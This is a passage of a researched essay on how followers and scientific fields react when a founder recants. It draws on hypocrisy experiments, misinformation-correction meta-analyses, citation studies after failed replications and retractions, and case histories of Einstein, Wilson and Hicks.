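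Politicians who changed their minds seemed more hypocritical if they had first defended their position on moral rather than practical grounds. The difference appeared in all 15 experiments and was statistically significant in 11. The other effects were less consistent. Politicians who abandoned a moral position seemed significantly less effective in five of the 15 experiments and received significantly less support in three of the five that measured it. Fradera calls the effect modest, though it held up when the researchers pooled the data from nearly 6,000 people. Participants who agreed with the new position saw only slightly less hypocrisy in the change.

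Every politician in this comparison had switched, so the result concerns only the extra penalty for having taken a moral stand. A 1979 experiment by Allgeier and colleagues comes closer to measuring the penalty for changing one's mind. Psychology students read the answers a stranger had given to the same survey on two occasions. If the answers had changed, the students thought the stranger weaker, less reliable and a worse leader.

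Helen Marsh's followers may hear her essay as a broken promise if they have come to think of leaving burned land alone as a duty to nature, even though her claim about forests is factual. Kreps and colleagues found that when a politician attributed a change of mind to a transforming experience, such as time spent with a prisoner on death row, participants saw the politician as more courageous but still hypocritical. An account of walking through the 400 burned sites might therefore help Marsh more than a table of results, although the table is better evidence.

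Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that the participants lacked most of what people normally use to recognise a sincere change of mind. They read a few lines of text, sometimes beside a stock photograph, so they could not judge the speaker's voice or face. They had no past dealings with the politician and did not know how often he or she had switched before, or what he or she stood to gain or lose. Fritz thinks people who had followed a leader for years would be slower to see hypocrisy.

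The objection identifies a real gap, but more information could also make the judgement harsher. A follower who knows that Marsh has taken a job with a seedling company has more reason to be suspicious than a stranger does. Seeing and hearing the speaker may not help much, since a review that Fritz cites found that people can tell lies from truth only 54% of the time. The Lynas experiment showed viewers a real speaker on video, and they rated him about as credible when he recanted as when he didn't. That fits Fritz's view, but they were judging a writer on a subject that few of them cared about, rather than a politician on the death penalty.

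Moral conviction may matter partly because it makes people sound certain. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes experiments by Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty. In one, participants read about a man who served vanilla ice cream at a party after recommending chocolate. They were more surprised, and thought him more hypocritical, if he had firmly advocated chocolate than if he had mildly preferred it. In another, a man who opposed the death penalty voted for it. Participants judged him less harshly if they read that he had happened to attend an event where speakers made the moral case for the death penalty.

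These men acted against what they had said, which differs from recanting. In *What Makes Hypocrisy?*, which reports experiments on how people use the word, participants found it more hypocritical to act against a stated attitude than to state two conflicting attitudes. Marsh would therefore probably suffer less for publishing the essay than for quietly planting seedlings while still selling the first book.

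If expressing certainty makes recanting more damaging, the founders who most need to be able to recant may find it hardest. A confident book recruits more readers than a hesitant one. In Adams's *U professor's study illustrates risks for a leader who changes mind*, Kreps similarly says that politicians who take a moral stance look inspiring and persuasive at first, but worse later if they change their minds. A founder who says from the start what evidence would refute the core claim gives followers less reason to be surprised by a later change of mind.

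Scientists may judge each other by different standards. For *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists to consider a researcher whose study others had repeated without getting the same result. The scientists thought admitting the error would harm the researcher's reputation less than refusing to admit it. They also overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a reputation.

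In that scenario, though, the evidence against the finding was already public, so keeping quiet would not have spared the researcher embarrassment. Marsh, by contrast, could have ignored the survey or blamed the deer. The scientists were also judging a hypothetical colleague, and nobody had built a career on the finding. Still, a movement whose members consider themselves scientific may punish a reversal less than voters do.

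### What remains of a claim after a correction

In an experiment on the continued influence of corrected information, published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people still drew on the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire, even though they remembered the correction.

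Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 such studies with 6,527 participants. On average, the false information still had a small effect after it was corrected. The correlation was −0.05, where 0 would mean no remaining effect and −1 is the extreme. This is equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it was barely statistically significant.

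Corrections worked better if they came from the source of the misinformation, gave a coherent account of what had happened, and fit the audience's worldview. They worked less well if people had thought the original source credible, had heard the claim many times, or had received the correction long after the claim. Marsh is the original source, which should help her. But her readers trusted her, have repeated the claim to each other in courses and newsletters, and have believed it for twenty years, far longer than the delay in any laboratory study.

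Delaying a correction sometimes helped in the simulations by LaCroix and colleagues. This is compatible with the finding that a late correction persuades each person less, because it could also reach more people.

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that corrections of scientific claims did not, on average, succeed. In the paper's corrected version, which draws on 245 results from 75 studies, the average effect is 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

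Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average mixed two different quantities. Simmons (2025) illustrates the problem in *Meaningless Means #4* with an imaginary study in which people see fake evidence that eating ants cures COVID. If the evidence raises their belief by 40 points and a correction then lowers it by 20, the correction has removed 20 points of false belief, counted as +20, and left 20, counted as −20. The average is zero, which suggests the correction had no effect, even though it removed half of the false belief.

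When Simmons separated the two kinds of result in the real data, corrections reduced false belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 remained. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) used a different statistical model and put the reduction at 0.39. Chan and Albarracín defended the pooled average as a measure of whether corrections remove more false belief than they leave, with zero meaning that the two amounts are equal. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities, so pooling also let them use more of the data. Another reason for pooling was that it made apparent gaps in the literature less visible. Studies with weak corrections seemed to be missing from one part of the literature, and studies with little lingering belief from the other.

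The sides also disagreed about how other researchers had understood the 2023 article. Butler and colleagues checked 52 papers and counted 18 that cited it as evidence that corrections of scientific claims do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín checked the same papers and counted six.

Chan and Albarracín's average measures the balance between correction and persistence, but calling it "not successful" is misleading, because their separate figure shows that corrections reduce false belief. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages, because the studies behind them are so different. The safer conclusion is that a correction usually reduces a false belief without eliminating it. That is still a problem for a movement, because followers who have lost half their confidence in Marsh's first book may keep making plans that depend on it.

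Laboratory results probably overstate how far real followers would move, because people who have just learned a claim have not yet connected it to their other beliefs. Another meta-analysis, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), found a correlation of 0.48 between receiving a correction and giving up the false belief when experimenters had invented the claim. For claims already circulating, the correlation was 0.14.

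The effect of a single announcement may also fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports an experiment in which simple reminders made the effects of corrections last longer. Marsh's followers might likewise need to hear her new position again, although a second essay adds hardly any evidence for it. Her reputation may also affect whether they accept it. In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more if its source had expertise and integrity. Followers who think the essay is hypocritical might then distrust her and discount the survey, much as agents do in O'Connor and Weatherall's model of mistrust.

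### Partisans whose leaders switch position

Experiments with party supporters can study people who were already committed to a leader or group. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope drew on Donald Trump's record of making both liberal and conservative statements on many policies. They told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one, then asked for their own opinions. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him, whether the position was liberal or conservative. People who called themselves conservatives were also among the most likely to follow him, even when the policy was liberal.

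None of these respondents heard Trump recant, since each learned of only one position on a given policy. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard studied actual reversals in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021). They surveyed the same Danish voters five times around two occasions when a party suddenly reversed its position on a major welfare issue. The party's supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, including some who had previously held the opposite view.

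This is the best evidence here that committed people can follow a reversal quickly, but it does not show why they do. A party that changes its position also publishes its reasons, so some voters may have found the arguments convincing while others deferred to the party. Opinions on welfare policy are also easy to change. A voter who adopts the new position doesn't have to find another job, whereas a technician at one of Marsh's field stations might.

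A party also changes its position as an organisation. Its ministers, press officers and local branches normally start repeating the new line together, so supporters soon hear it from all the party figures they trust. But a founder may change their mind alone. On the day Marsh's essay appears, the society's course still assigns the first book, and Ines's colleagues still hold their old view. The Danish supporters could stay loyal to their party by changing their minds, but Ines may have to choose between Marsh and the society.

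In most of the other experiments, participants met a speaker once, answered questions within minutes and never had to explain their answers to a colleague. To measure the effect of a reversal on real followers, Marsh would have to send the essay to half of the field stations, chosen at random, some weeks before the others. Researchers could then compare what the two groups believed and what they did with their plots. Staff at different stations would talk to each other, which would weaken the comparison, and no uninformed group would remain after publication. The experiment could therefore measure only the first few weeks of a process that may take years.

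## How often researchers disown their findings, and what citations do afterwards

Scientific journals record this slower process, showing when researchers withdrew or corrected a finding and which later articles kept citing it, sometimes for decades. Most of these findings are much smaller than a founder's core claim, but there are enough of them to tally.

### Researchers who lost confidence

The 13 statements in which psychologists disowned their own results came from the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer and colleagues started after the psychologist Dana Carney publicly disowned her work on power posing. Commentators on social media welcomed the project, and its website had about 4,700 page views. But only six of the statements arrived before the first call closed in July 2018. The other seven came after the organisers circulated a draft article.

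In seven of the statements, researchers admitted to some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses or measures and reporting the ones that worked. Stefan Schmukle, for example, had looked for a link between men's finger lengths and how masculine they implicitly considered themselves. He had two measures of each, which made four possible combinations, and he reported only the one that gave a statistically significant result.

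An anonymous survey suggested that many more researchers doubted their own findings. Of the 316 who completed it, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% were not sure whether they had. Rohrer and colleagues asked the 44% about the case for which they felt most responsible. Of these, 52% blamed questionable research practices such as p-hacking. Only 17% said that their loss of confidence was on public record, usually in a later publication, a talk or a social media post with no direct link to the original article.

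Those who had kept quiet could give several reasons. The most common, at 68%, was that they did not feel sure enough. Forty-six percent thought a statement unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% worried about how others would react. A quarter knew of no suitable place to publish such a statement, and a quarter did not know how best to word it.

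Rohrer and colleagues recruited through Twitter, Facebook pages and mailing lists, some of them devoted to research methods, so the survey probably attracted people who already worried about unreliable findings. Losing confidence in one result is also a smaller step than giving up a core claim. The 44% is therefore a poor guide to how many founders have private doubts.

Even so, the survey shows that an author's silence may mean little. About 139 respondents had lost confidence in one of their findings, and about 24 of them had said so publicly. Of the other 292 respondents, about 115 (39%) had also lost confidence in a finding. Learning that a respondent had never gone public would therefore lower the chance that they had lost confidence only from 44% to 39%. If Helen Marsh publishes nothing about replanting for five years, Ines should not count each year as a new endorsement of the first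 book.

The reasons for silence also suggest which changes of mind become public. Researchers who speak up are likely to be surer that they were wrong, have better-known findings, and have fewer co-authors to upset than those who stay silent. A founder who came to doubt an idea is probably less likely to appear in a collection of famous reversals than one who adopted the opposite view.

Formal corrections are rarer still. *Correction notices in psychology* found that journals publish about one correction for every 100 psychology articles. Yet when researchers checked 35 articles in the journal *Cognition* that had published their data, 24 contained at least one number that the checkers could not reproduce on their own. *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?* (Ribeiro, Mena-Chalco and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,906 research articles that journals had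 retracted for error between 2010 and 2021. The notices for only 464 of them (16%) said that the authors had asked for the retraction and attributed it solely to an honest mistake. Some of those authors may have acted only because an editor or someone else asked them to.

### When other researchers contradict a finding

An author's silence would matter less if other scientists dropped a finding once someone else had contradicted it. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, studied four psychology effects that large teams had failed to reproduce. The new samples were 23 to 211 times as large as the originals, and the effects almost disappeared.

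Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 articles that cited the original studies of four effects, and judged whether each citation supported the effect. The two best-known effects were ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next, and facial feedback, the idea that expressions influence feelings. According to the second idea, people find cartoons funnier while holding a pen in their teeth, which forces a kind of smile.

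| | Ego depletion | Facial feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 67 people, 1998 | 92 people, 1988 |
| Replication | 2,141 people, 2016 | 2,124 people, 2016 |
| Citations of the original in 2015 and in 2019 | 191 and 199 | 56 and 41 |
| Favourable share of citations, before and after the replication | 79% and 77% | 88% and 78% |
| Share of citing articles that also cited the replication, 2017 and 2019 | 20% and 18% | 13% and 41% |

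The original study of ego depletion lost little support, and about four in five of the articles that cited it left out the replication. The study of facial feedback lost more support than the percentages suggest, because its total citations fell too. If the 78% held in 2019, its favourable citations fell by a third, from about 49 a year to about 32, while other articles of the same age from the same journal were gaining citations. The other two studies, on whether reminders of money or of the American flag change people's attitudes, had too few citations to show a clear trend, but no more than half of the articles citing them mentioned the replication in any year.

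Sixty articles cited both an original study and its replication and still sided with the original, but only 31 explained why. Articles that defended an original study usually argued that the replication had used different methods or that the effect appears only under certain conditions.

The original authors wrote or co-wrote only three of the 45 articles containing such defences, and their earlier collaborators contributed to nine. These counts exclude the year of each replication, when the original authors were most likely to reply. Even so, a claim can evidently have many defenders with no close tie to the person who made it famous, and they may have little reason to abandon it if that person recants.

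Studies that covered more findings have mostly detected little change in citations. Several used the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which repeated about 100 published experiments and reported the results in 2015. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, examined 95 of the replications and found little evidence that citations had adjusted. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 of the original articles. Those that failed to replicate lost 5% to 9% of their citations relative to those that succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication attempt.

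Economists seem no quicker to react. In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) started with 204 replicated studies. Replications had contradicted 54% of them. They matched as many of the 204 as they could with unreplicated studies that had received nearly the same number of citations in each earlier year. They found no sign that a negative result reduced a study's citations over the next three to five years. Replicated studies received slightly more citations than their matches, perhaps because the replication drew attention to them or because replicators picked studies that were already attracting interest. Coupé and Reed caution that failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none.

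Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They compared the citations of 228 articles after a failed replication with what each article's earlier trend predicted. Average citations fell from about 24 a year to 21, or by 14%, and the decline grew with time. The study had no comparison group of articles that hadn't failed to replicate, so part of the fall could reflect psychologists' growing suspicion of small, old studies in general during those years.

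These results conflict less than they appear to. Von Hippel's 5% to 9% is not far from 14%, and a study of fewer than 100 articles can easily miss a decline of that size. In psychology, a published contradiction probably reduces citations slowly and only slightly. Hardwicke and colleagues report that, in 2007, Tatsioni and colleagues showed a similar problem in medicine, where claims from observational studies can keep receiving favourable citations after randomised trials have strongly contradicted them.

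### When authors ask for the retraction

Fritz Strack and Roy Baumeister, who led the original and best-known studies on facial feedback and ego depletion, conceded nothing, and both published objections to the replications. A retraction that authors request themselves is closer to a founder's reversal. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) separated these from other retractions. Authors had reported the error themselves in 312 of 1,423 retractions across the sciences, or 22%. The researchers then compared retracted articles with others that had been cited about as often before the retraction.

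| | Authors reported the error | Authors did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of yearly citations to the retracted article, after five years or more | 86% | 82% |
| Loss of yearly citations to each of the authors' earlier articles, after five years or more | None detected | 12.5% |

For the retracted article, it made almost no difference who had reported the error, perhaps because readers respond more to the journal's notice than to the author's opinion. If so, Marsh's essay may do less than a retraction would, because it puts no notice on the copies of the first book in the society's library. Retractions also usually rest on stronger evidence than failed replications do. Journals retract articles when an error or misconduct has made the findings unreliable, whereas a failed replication leaves more room for argument. That could explain much of the gap between losing over 80% of citations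 and losing 14%.

After a retraction, each of an author's earlier articles lost only a few citations, but authors had about 26 such articles on average, so the total loss was nearly as large as that of the retracted article itself. Authors who had reported their own errors did not see this loss in their earlier work. That fits the survey in which scientists expected a researcher who admitted an error to suffer less than one who refused to admit it. But Lu and colleagues point out that the self-reported errors may also have been more innocent, so readers may have been responding to the type of error rather than to the admission.

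Authors who ask a journal to retract their paper haven't always changed their minds. *Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2011 article on processing brain scans that a journal retracted in 2014 at the authors' request. They had asked because it closely resembled an article other researchers had published two years earlier, not because anyone had concluded that the method was wrong. The article received another 14 citations after the retraction, but these weren't citations of a claim its authors had renounced.

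Experiments can test more directly whether an author's concession has any effect beyond that of contradictory results. Eriksson and Simpson (2013) reported three in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*. Belief in a finding fell sharply when its authors acknowledged that new results had invalidated it, and also when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original study rather than in a different one. The experiments measured belief among the wider public rather than among specialists.

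### When a leading scientist dies

Founders also lose influence over a field when they die. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this in the life sciences. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

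After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had made up for the decline. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The growth was concentrated in papers that later became influential, with about 38% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The newcomers also drew more on research from outside the subfield.

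The dead scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. More outsiders entered a field when the scientist had been especially eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues think they had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders also seem to have entered fields where the remaining researchers were close-knit.

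A death, unlike a reversal, gives nobody a reason to think a claim is false. The collaborators may have published less because they had lost a colleague, and the newcomers' papers did not generally overturn the dead scientist's conclusions. A founder who recants gives followers evidence about a particular claim but remains in the field. If ecologists from elsewhere hesitated to work on burned forest while Marsh dominated the subject, they may still hesitate after her essay. The society might then adopt her new view as readily as it adopted her old one, without any outsider having tested either.

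### What citations cannot show

Clark and colleagues collected estimates that between 3% and 12% of citations after a failed replication are critical. Their own study did not separate favorable citations from critical ones, so support for the findings probably fell by more than 14%.

Other citations are ceremonial. Authors may cite a famous study because readers expect it, or to show where a topic began, without relying on its result. Hardwicke and colleagues set aside citations that took no position, such as those that only mentioned a procedure, but a favourable sentence doesn't show whether its author thought about the claim or copied the reference from an earlier article.

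Citations can also hide a change of mind, because people who stop believing a finding may stop mentioning it. Suppose 100 researchers each cite Marsh's first book favourably every year. If half of them stop believing it and never cite it again, every remaining citation will still be favourable. Total citations will have halved, but declining interest in the subject could have the same effect. Hardwicke and colleagues call a drop in favourable citations with few critical ones "passive" correction, and researchers silently dropping the book would produce the same pattern.

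Asking researchers what they believe gives somewhat different results. Hardwicke and colleagues mention a 2021 study by McDiarmid and colleagues in which psychologists who saw replication results often revised their beliefs, though only modestly. Those psychologists knew that someone was studying their reactions, and they had the new results in front of them, whereas most authors who cite ego depletion may never have looked for the replication.

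### Making a withdrawal visible

Some proposed remedies aim to make it easier for authors to speak up. Retractions most often follow misconduct, so an honest author may fear looking like a fraud. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that journals use a separate label, such as "voluntary withdrawal", when the author has asked for the retraction. In *A Personal Note on "Retraction Notes"*, Matsubara (2025) was still asking journals to state in the notice's title when the author had requested the retraction. Rebecca Willén, one of the 13 psychologists, would rather add to old articles than remove them, because the threat of retraction could discourage researchers from being honest. She proposes that they attach statements disclosing how they really did each study.

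Another option is to publish articles in versions, as developers do with software, and keep the old ones available. A journal did something close to this with an article by Julia Strand, another of the 13. Strand and her colleagues had reported that watching a circle that pulsed in time with speech reduced listening effort. She then found that a programming error had slowed people's responses whenever the circle was absent. The journal published a replacement, whose title says that the circle *increases* listening effort, and linked the original to it.

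Other proposals would help readers find a correction that already exists. In January 2018 a German newspaper uncritically reported a study claiming that people with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann, who wrote the study, had helped publish a correction four years earlier. Once someone told the journalist, she published her own correction within a month. Von Hippel recommends that journals require authors to cite replications alongside the original findings, and that search engines rank replications higher. Since 2019 the reference manager Zotero has warned users when an article in their library has been retracted, and Hardwicke and colleagues suggest similar alerts for replications. Replication alerts would be harder to automate, because someone has to judge whether a new study really tests the old one.

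The evidence that such measures work is mostly indirect. Rohrer and colleagues did not test theirs and say it is hard to predict which would succeed. Eriksson and Simpson's result suggests that a correction does more good when it appears where the original did, and the retraction data suggest that a formal notice is effective. Neither shows that a gentler label would reduce citations as much as the word "retracted" does. With a gentler label, more authors might come forward, but readers might have less reason to stop citing the withdrawn papers. A journal could test this by randomly assigning different labels to comparable withdrawals and tracking citations for several years.

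## Case histories from the sciences

On average, a finding loses few citations when someone contradicts it, but this doesn't explain why researchers in one field follow a founder's change of mind and those in another ignore it. Explaining the difference requires studying individual cases closely enough to judge the science. Albert Einstein, E. O. Wilson, John Hicks, Dana Carney and Noam Chomsky all gave up ideas that had made them or their fields famous, and their colleagues responded in very different ways.

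### Einstein and the cosmological constant

In February 1917, Einstein applied general relativity, his new theory of gravity, to the universe as a whole. He assumed that the universe stays the same size, since he knew of no evidence that it was changing. But gravity pulls matter together, and his equations did not allow a universe full of matter to stand still. He therefore added a term that acts as a repulsion over very long distances. Physicists now call it the cosmological constant. In Einstein's solution, the constant λ had to match the average density of matter, ρ, exactly:

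λ = κρ/2

where κ is a fixed number that reflects the strength of gravity.

Einstein was uneasy about the cosmological constant from the start. *One Hundred Years of the Cosmological Constant* (O'Raifeartaigh, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2017) quotes a letter from 1917 in which he predicted that most colleagues would see it as a "superfluous stunt". In another letter that year, he told the astronomer Willem de Sitter that conviction was "a good mainspring, but a bad judge" and that observations would one day decide whether the constant was zero.

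Edwin Hubble reported in 1929 that more distant galaxies are moving away from us faster, which suggested that the universe is expanding. In April 1931, Einstein published a model of an expanding universe without the cosmological constant. He gave two main reasons for dropping it (translated in O'Raifeartaigh and McCann, 2013, *Einstein's cosmic model of 1931 revisited*). First, his static universe was unstable, as Arthur Eddington had shown the year before. If matter became slightly denser than the formula requires, gravity would make the universe shrink, which would make it denser still. If matter became slightly thinner, the universe would expand without stopping. Second, Hubble's results had removed any need for a static universe. Einstein also called the constant "theoretically unsatisfactory".

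In 1932 Einstein and de Sitter proposed an even simpler model, which also left out the curvature of space. According to *1932 Efforts of Persuasion on the Part of Einstein* (2015), Einstein cared less about the models than about showing that the cosmological constant was unnecessary. The physicist George Gamow later reported that Einstein had called the constant his "biggest blunder", though historians disagree about whether he used those words.

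Einstein's reasons for dropping the cosmological constant show that he no longer needed it, but not that its value is zero. The physicist Richard Tolman made this point to him in a letter of September 1931. The constant belonged to the most general form of the equations of general relativity and nobody had measured it, so setting it to zero seemed to Tolman "arbitrary and not necessarily correct".

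Other cosmologists still had uses for the cosmological constant after Einstein abandoned it. Without the constant, Hubble's measurements implied that the expansion had begun only about 2 billion years ago, which made the universe younger than the oldest rocks on Earth. Georges Lemaître showed that, with a suitable constant, the universe could expand, almost pause for as long as necessary, and then speed up. The pause would also give galaxies time to form. Eddington thought the constant explained why the universe expands at all, and wrote that he would "as soon think of reverting to Newtonian theory" as drop it.

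Most astronomers did drop the cosmological constant. The 1932 model needed only two measurements, the rate of expansion and the density of matter, and it became their standard model for decades. O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues conclude that astronomers set the constant aside for convenience, while theorists never gave it up entirely. In the late 1960s, several physicists revived Lemaître's model to explain why so many quasars, very bright and distant objects, seemed to lie at a similar distance. Astronomers then found quasars that did not fit. At a conference in 1973, Vahe Petrosian proposed sending Lemaître's models and the constant back "until their next reappearance".

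By the early 1990s, some theorists were again arguing for the cosmological constant, because it reconciled several measurements of the universe's age, shape and density. The most direct evidence came in 1998 from exploding stars called type Ia supernovae, whose true brightness astronomers can estimate. In *Observational Evidence from Supernovae for an Accelerating Universe and a Cosmological Constant*, Riess, Filippenko and colleagues compared 16 distant supernovae with 34 nearby ones. The distant ones were 10% to 15% farther away than they should have been in a universe with little matter and no constant, which suggested that the universe's expansion was speeding up. A second team soon reported a similar result.

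Matter alone cannot cause this. Cosmologists describe the slowing of the expansion with the number

*q* = ½ × Ω<sub>M</sub> − Ω<sub>Λ</sub>

where Ω<sub>M</sub> and Ω<sub>Λ</sub> measure the energy density of matter and of the constant on a common scale. Without the constant, *q* cannot be negative. With the values that cosmologists settled on after 1998, about 0.3 and 0.7, it is 0.15 − 0.7 = −0.55, and the negative sign means that the expansion is accelerating.

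Cosmologists are now asking whether the cosmological constant is constant. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, review evidence that the repulsion cosmologists call dark energy has changed over time. In 2025, one combination of data favoured a changing dark energy at 4.2 sigma, a measure of how unlikely a result is to be due to chance. After astronomers recalibrated the supernovae, the figure fell to between 3.2 and 3.4, below the usual discovery threshold of 5. Lahav and Shah put the odds at about 5:1 in favour of change, which they find interesting but nothing to "bet the house on". *Supernovae Unite* (2026), an analysis of 2,884 supernovae, gives a similar 3.3 sigma, and *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) concludes that the matter is unsettled. Neither side proposes going back to a universe without dark energy.

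Eddington and Lemaître were therefore right to keep the cosmological constant, though several of their reasons were poor. The age problem arose mostly because Hubble had overestimated the rate of expansion, by a factor of nearly seven according to estimates from the late 1950s, and later observations of quasars ruled out Lemaître's long pause in the expansion. Tolman's argument has lasted better because it relied only on the principle that nobody should assume the value of a quantity they haven't measured. Einstein had said much the same to de Sitter in 1917.

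### Wilson and inclusive fitness

Many ants, bees and termites spend their lives as workers and never reproduce. This is a puzzle for evolutionary theory, since a gene that makes its carrier sterile gets no descendants through that carrier. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that the carrier's relatives are likely to have copies of the same gene. Selection can favour helping them if

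*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, and for half-siblings ¼. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its sister can raise three more. Since ½ × 3 = 1.5 is greater than 1, genes for helping can spread. If the bird helps a half-sister, the result is 0.75, and they cannot.

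Inclusive fitness extends this into a way of counting offspring. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) explains that each animal gets credit for the offspring its own behaviour produces, with relatives' offspring weighted by *r*, but not for extra offspring it has because others helped. The three additional chicks therefore count for the bird that helped and not for its sister, because counting them for both would exaggerate the advantage of helping.

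E. O. Wilson did a great deal to spread Hamilton's theory. Wilson, a Harvard expert on ants, founded sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *35 Who Made a Difference*, he hailed Hamilton's "kin selection" as one of the field's cornerstones. In 2010 he reversed his position in a *Nature* article written with two mathematical biologists, Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita. They argued that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions, and that biologists would do better to model directly how genes spread through a population. In their own model of how sterile workers evolve, relatedness seemed to matter much less than Hamilton had thought.

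Wilson's reasons came partly from natural history, since genetic tests had shown that workers in some insect colonies were less closely related than he and others had assumed. Discover's *E. O. Wilson has not changed his position on altruism* casts doubt on whether he had ever fully accepted Hamilton's theory. If he hadn't, this was less of a reversal than it looked. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, says without qualification that Wilson had been one of the theory's main proponents and "revoked his earlier stance".

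Biologists responded with several critical replies, one with 137 signatures. The signatures show that Wilson's standing was not enough to persuade the field, but they are weaker evidence about whether he was right about ants. Many of the signatories had learned the theory from the same books and teachers, so their opinions, like those of Ines's colleagues, were not independent.

*Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller, 2015) tested the 2010 article's model on a wider range of cases and judged the article's three novel conclusions "essentially false". It found that relatedness did affect whether sterile workers evolved. *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* (Nowak and Allen, 2015) replied that critics had misrepresented the article and used dubious mathematics. According to *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*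 (Queller, Rong and Liao, 2015), Nowak and Allen now said only that if relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species evolve workers. Hamilton's rule already implies this, because if *r* is the same everywhere, only *b* and *c* can make a difference.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes kin selection, a process in nature, from inclusive fitness, a method of analysing it. Someone can think the method clumsy and still accept that animals evolve to help their relatives. Wilson rejected both, and the Harvard Crimson's review of his 2012 book *The Social Conquest of Earth* called it a "professional about-face" because he denied that kin selection had produced sterile workers.

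Most of the field kept inclusive fitness theory. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) still used it to study how young stingless bees develop into workers or queens. Nowak and others went on building models without it, and *Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects* (Doebeli and Abouheif, 2016) suggested that such models might explain important aspects of social evolution.

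More recently, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have argued that inclusive fitness leaves out too much of the help that animals receive. They propose a measure called "folk inclusive fitness" that adds it back. Wild and West reply that the two misunderstand the method, which leaves out only help that differs from the population's average. The mathematics is still in dispute in late 2026, but Wilson's claim that relatedness is unimportant has found little support.

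### Hicks and the IS–LM model

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes published *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, which many economists found bewildering. That September, three of them presented papers at a meeting in Oxford to clarify it. All three used similar algebra, according to *Old, New and Post Keynesian Perspectives on the IS-LM Framework*, but only John Hicks drew diagrams. He published his paper in April 1937 as *Mr. Keynes and the "Classics"*. Alvin Hansen and others later modified his diagram, and it became the IS–LM model.

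The diagram has two curves relating national income to the interest rate. Along the IS curve, investment equals saving. It slopes down because cheaper borrowing raises investment and therefore income. Along the LM curve, the amount of money people want to hold equals the amount that exists. It slopes up because people with higher incomes need more money for their purchases, and if the supply is fixed, the interest rate has to rise until they are content with what there is. The economy is supposed to settle where the curves cross.

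With made-up numbers, suppose the IS curve is

income = 1,100 − 20 × interest rate

and the LM curve is

income = 900 + 20 × interest rate

A student can see on a blackboard in a minute how government spending affects income in the IS-LM model. In this example, the IS and LM curves first cross at an interest rate of 5% and an income of 1,000. If the government spends enough to move the IS curve up to 1,180 − 20 × interest rate, they cross at 7% and 1,040. Income would have risen by 80 if the interest rate had stayed at 5%, but it rises by only 40 because higher borrowing costs discourage some private investment.

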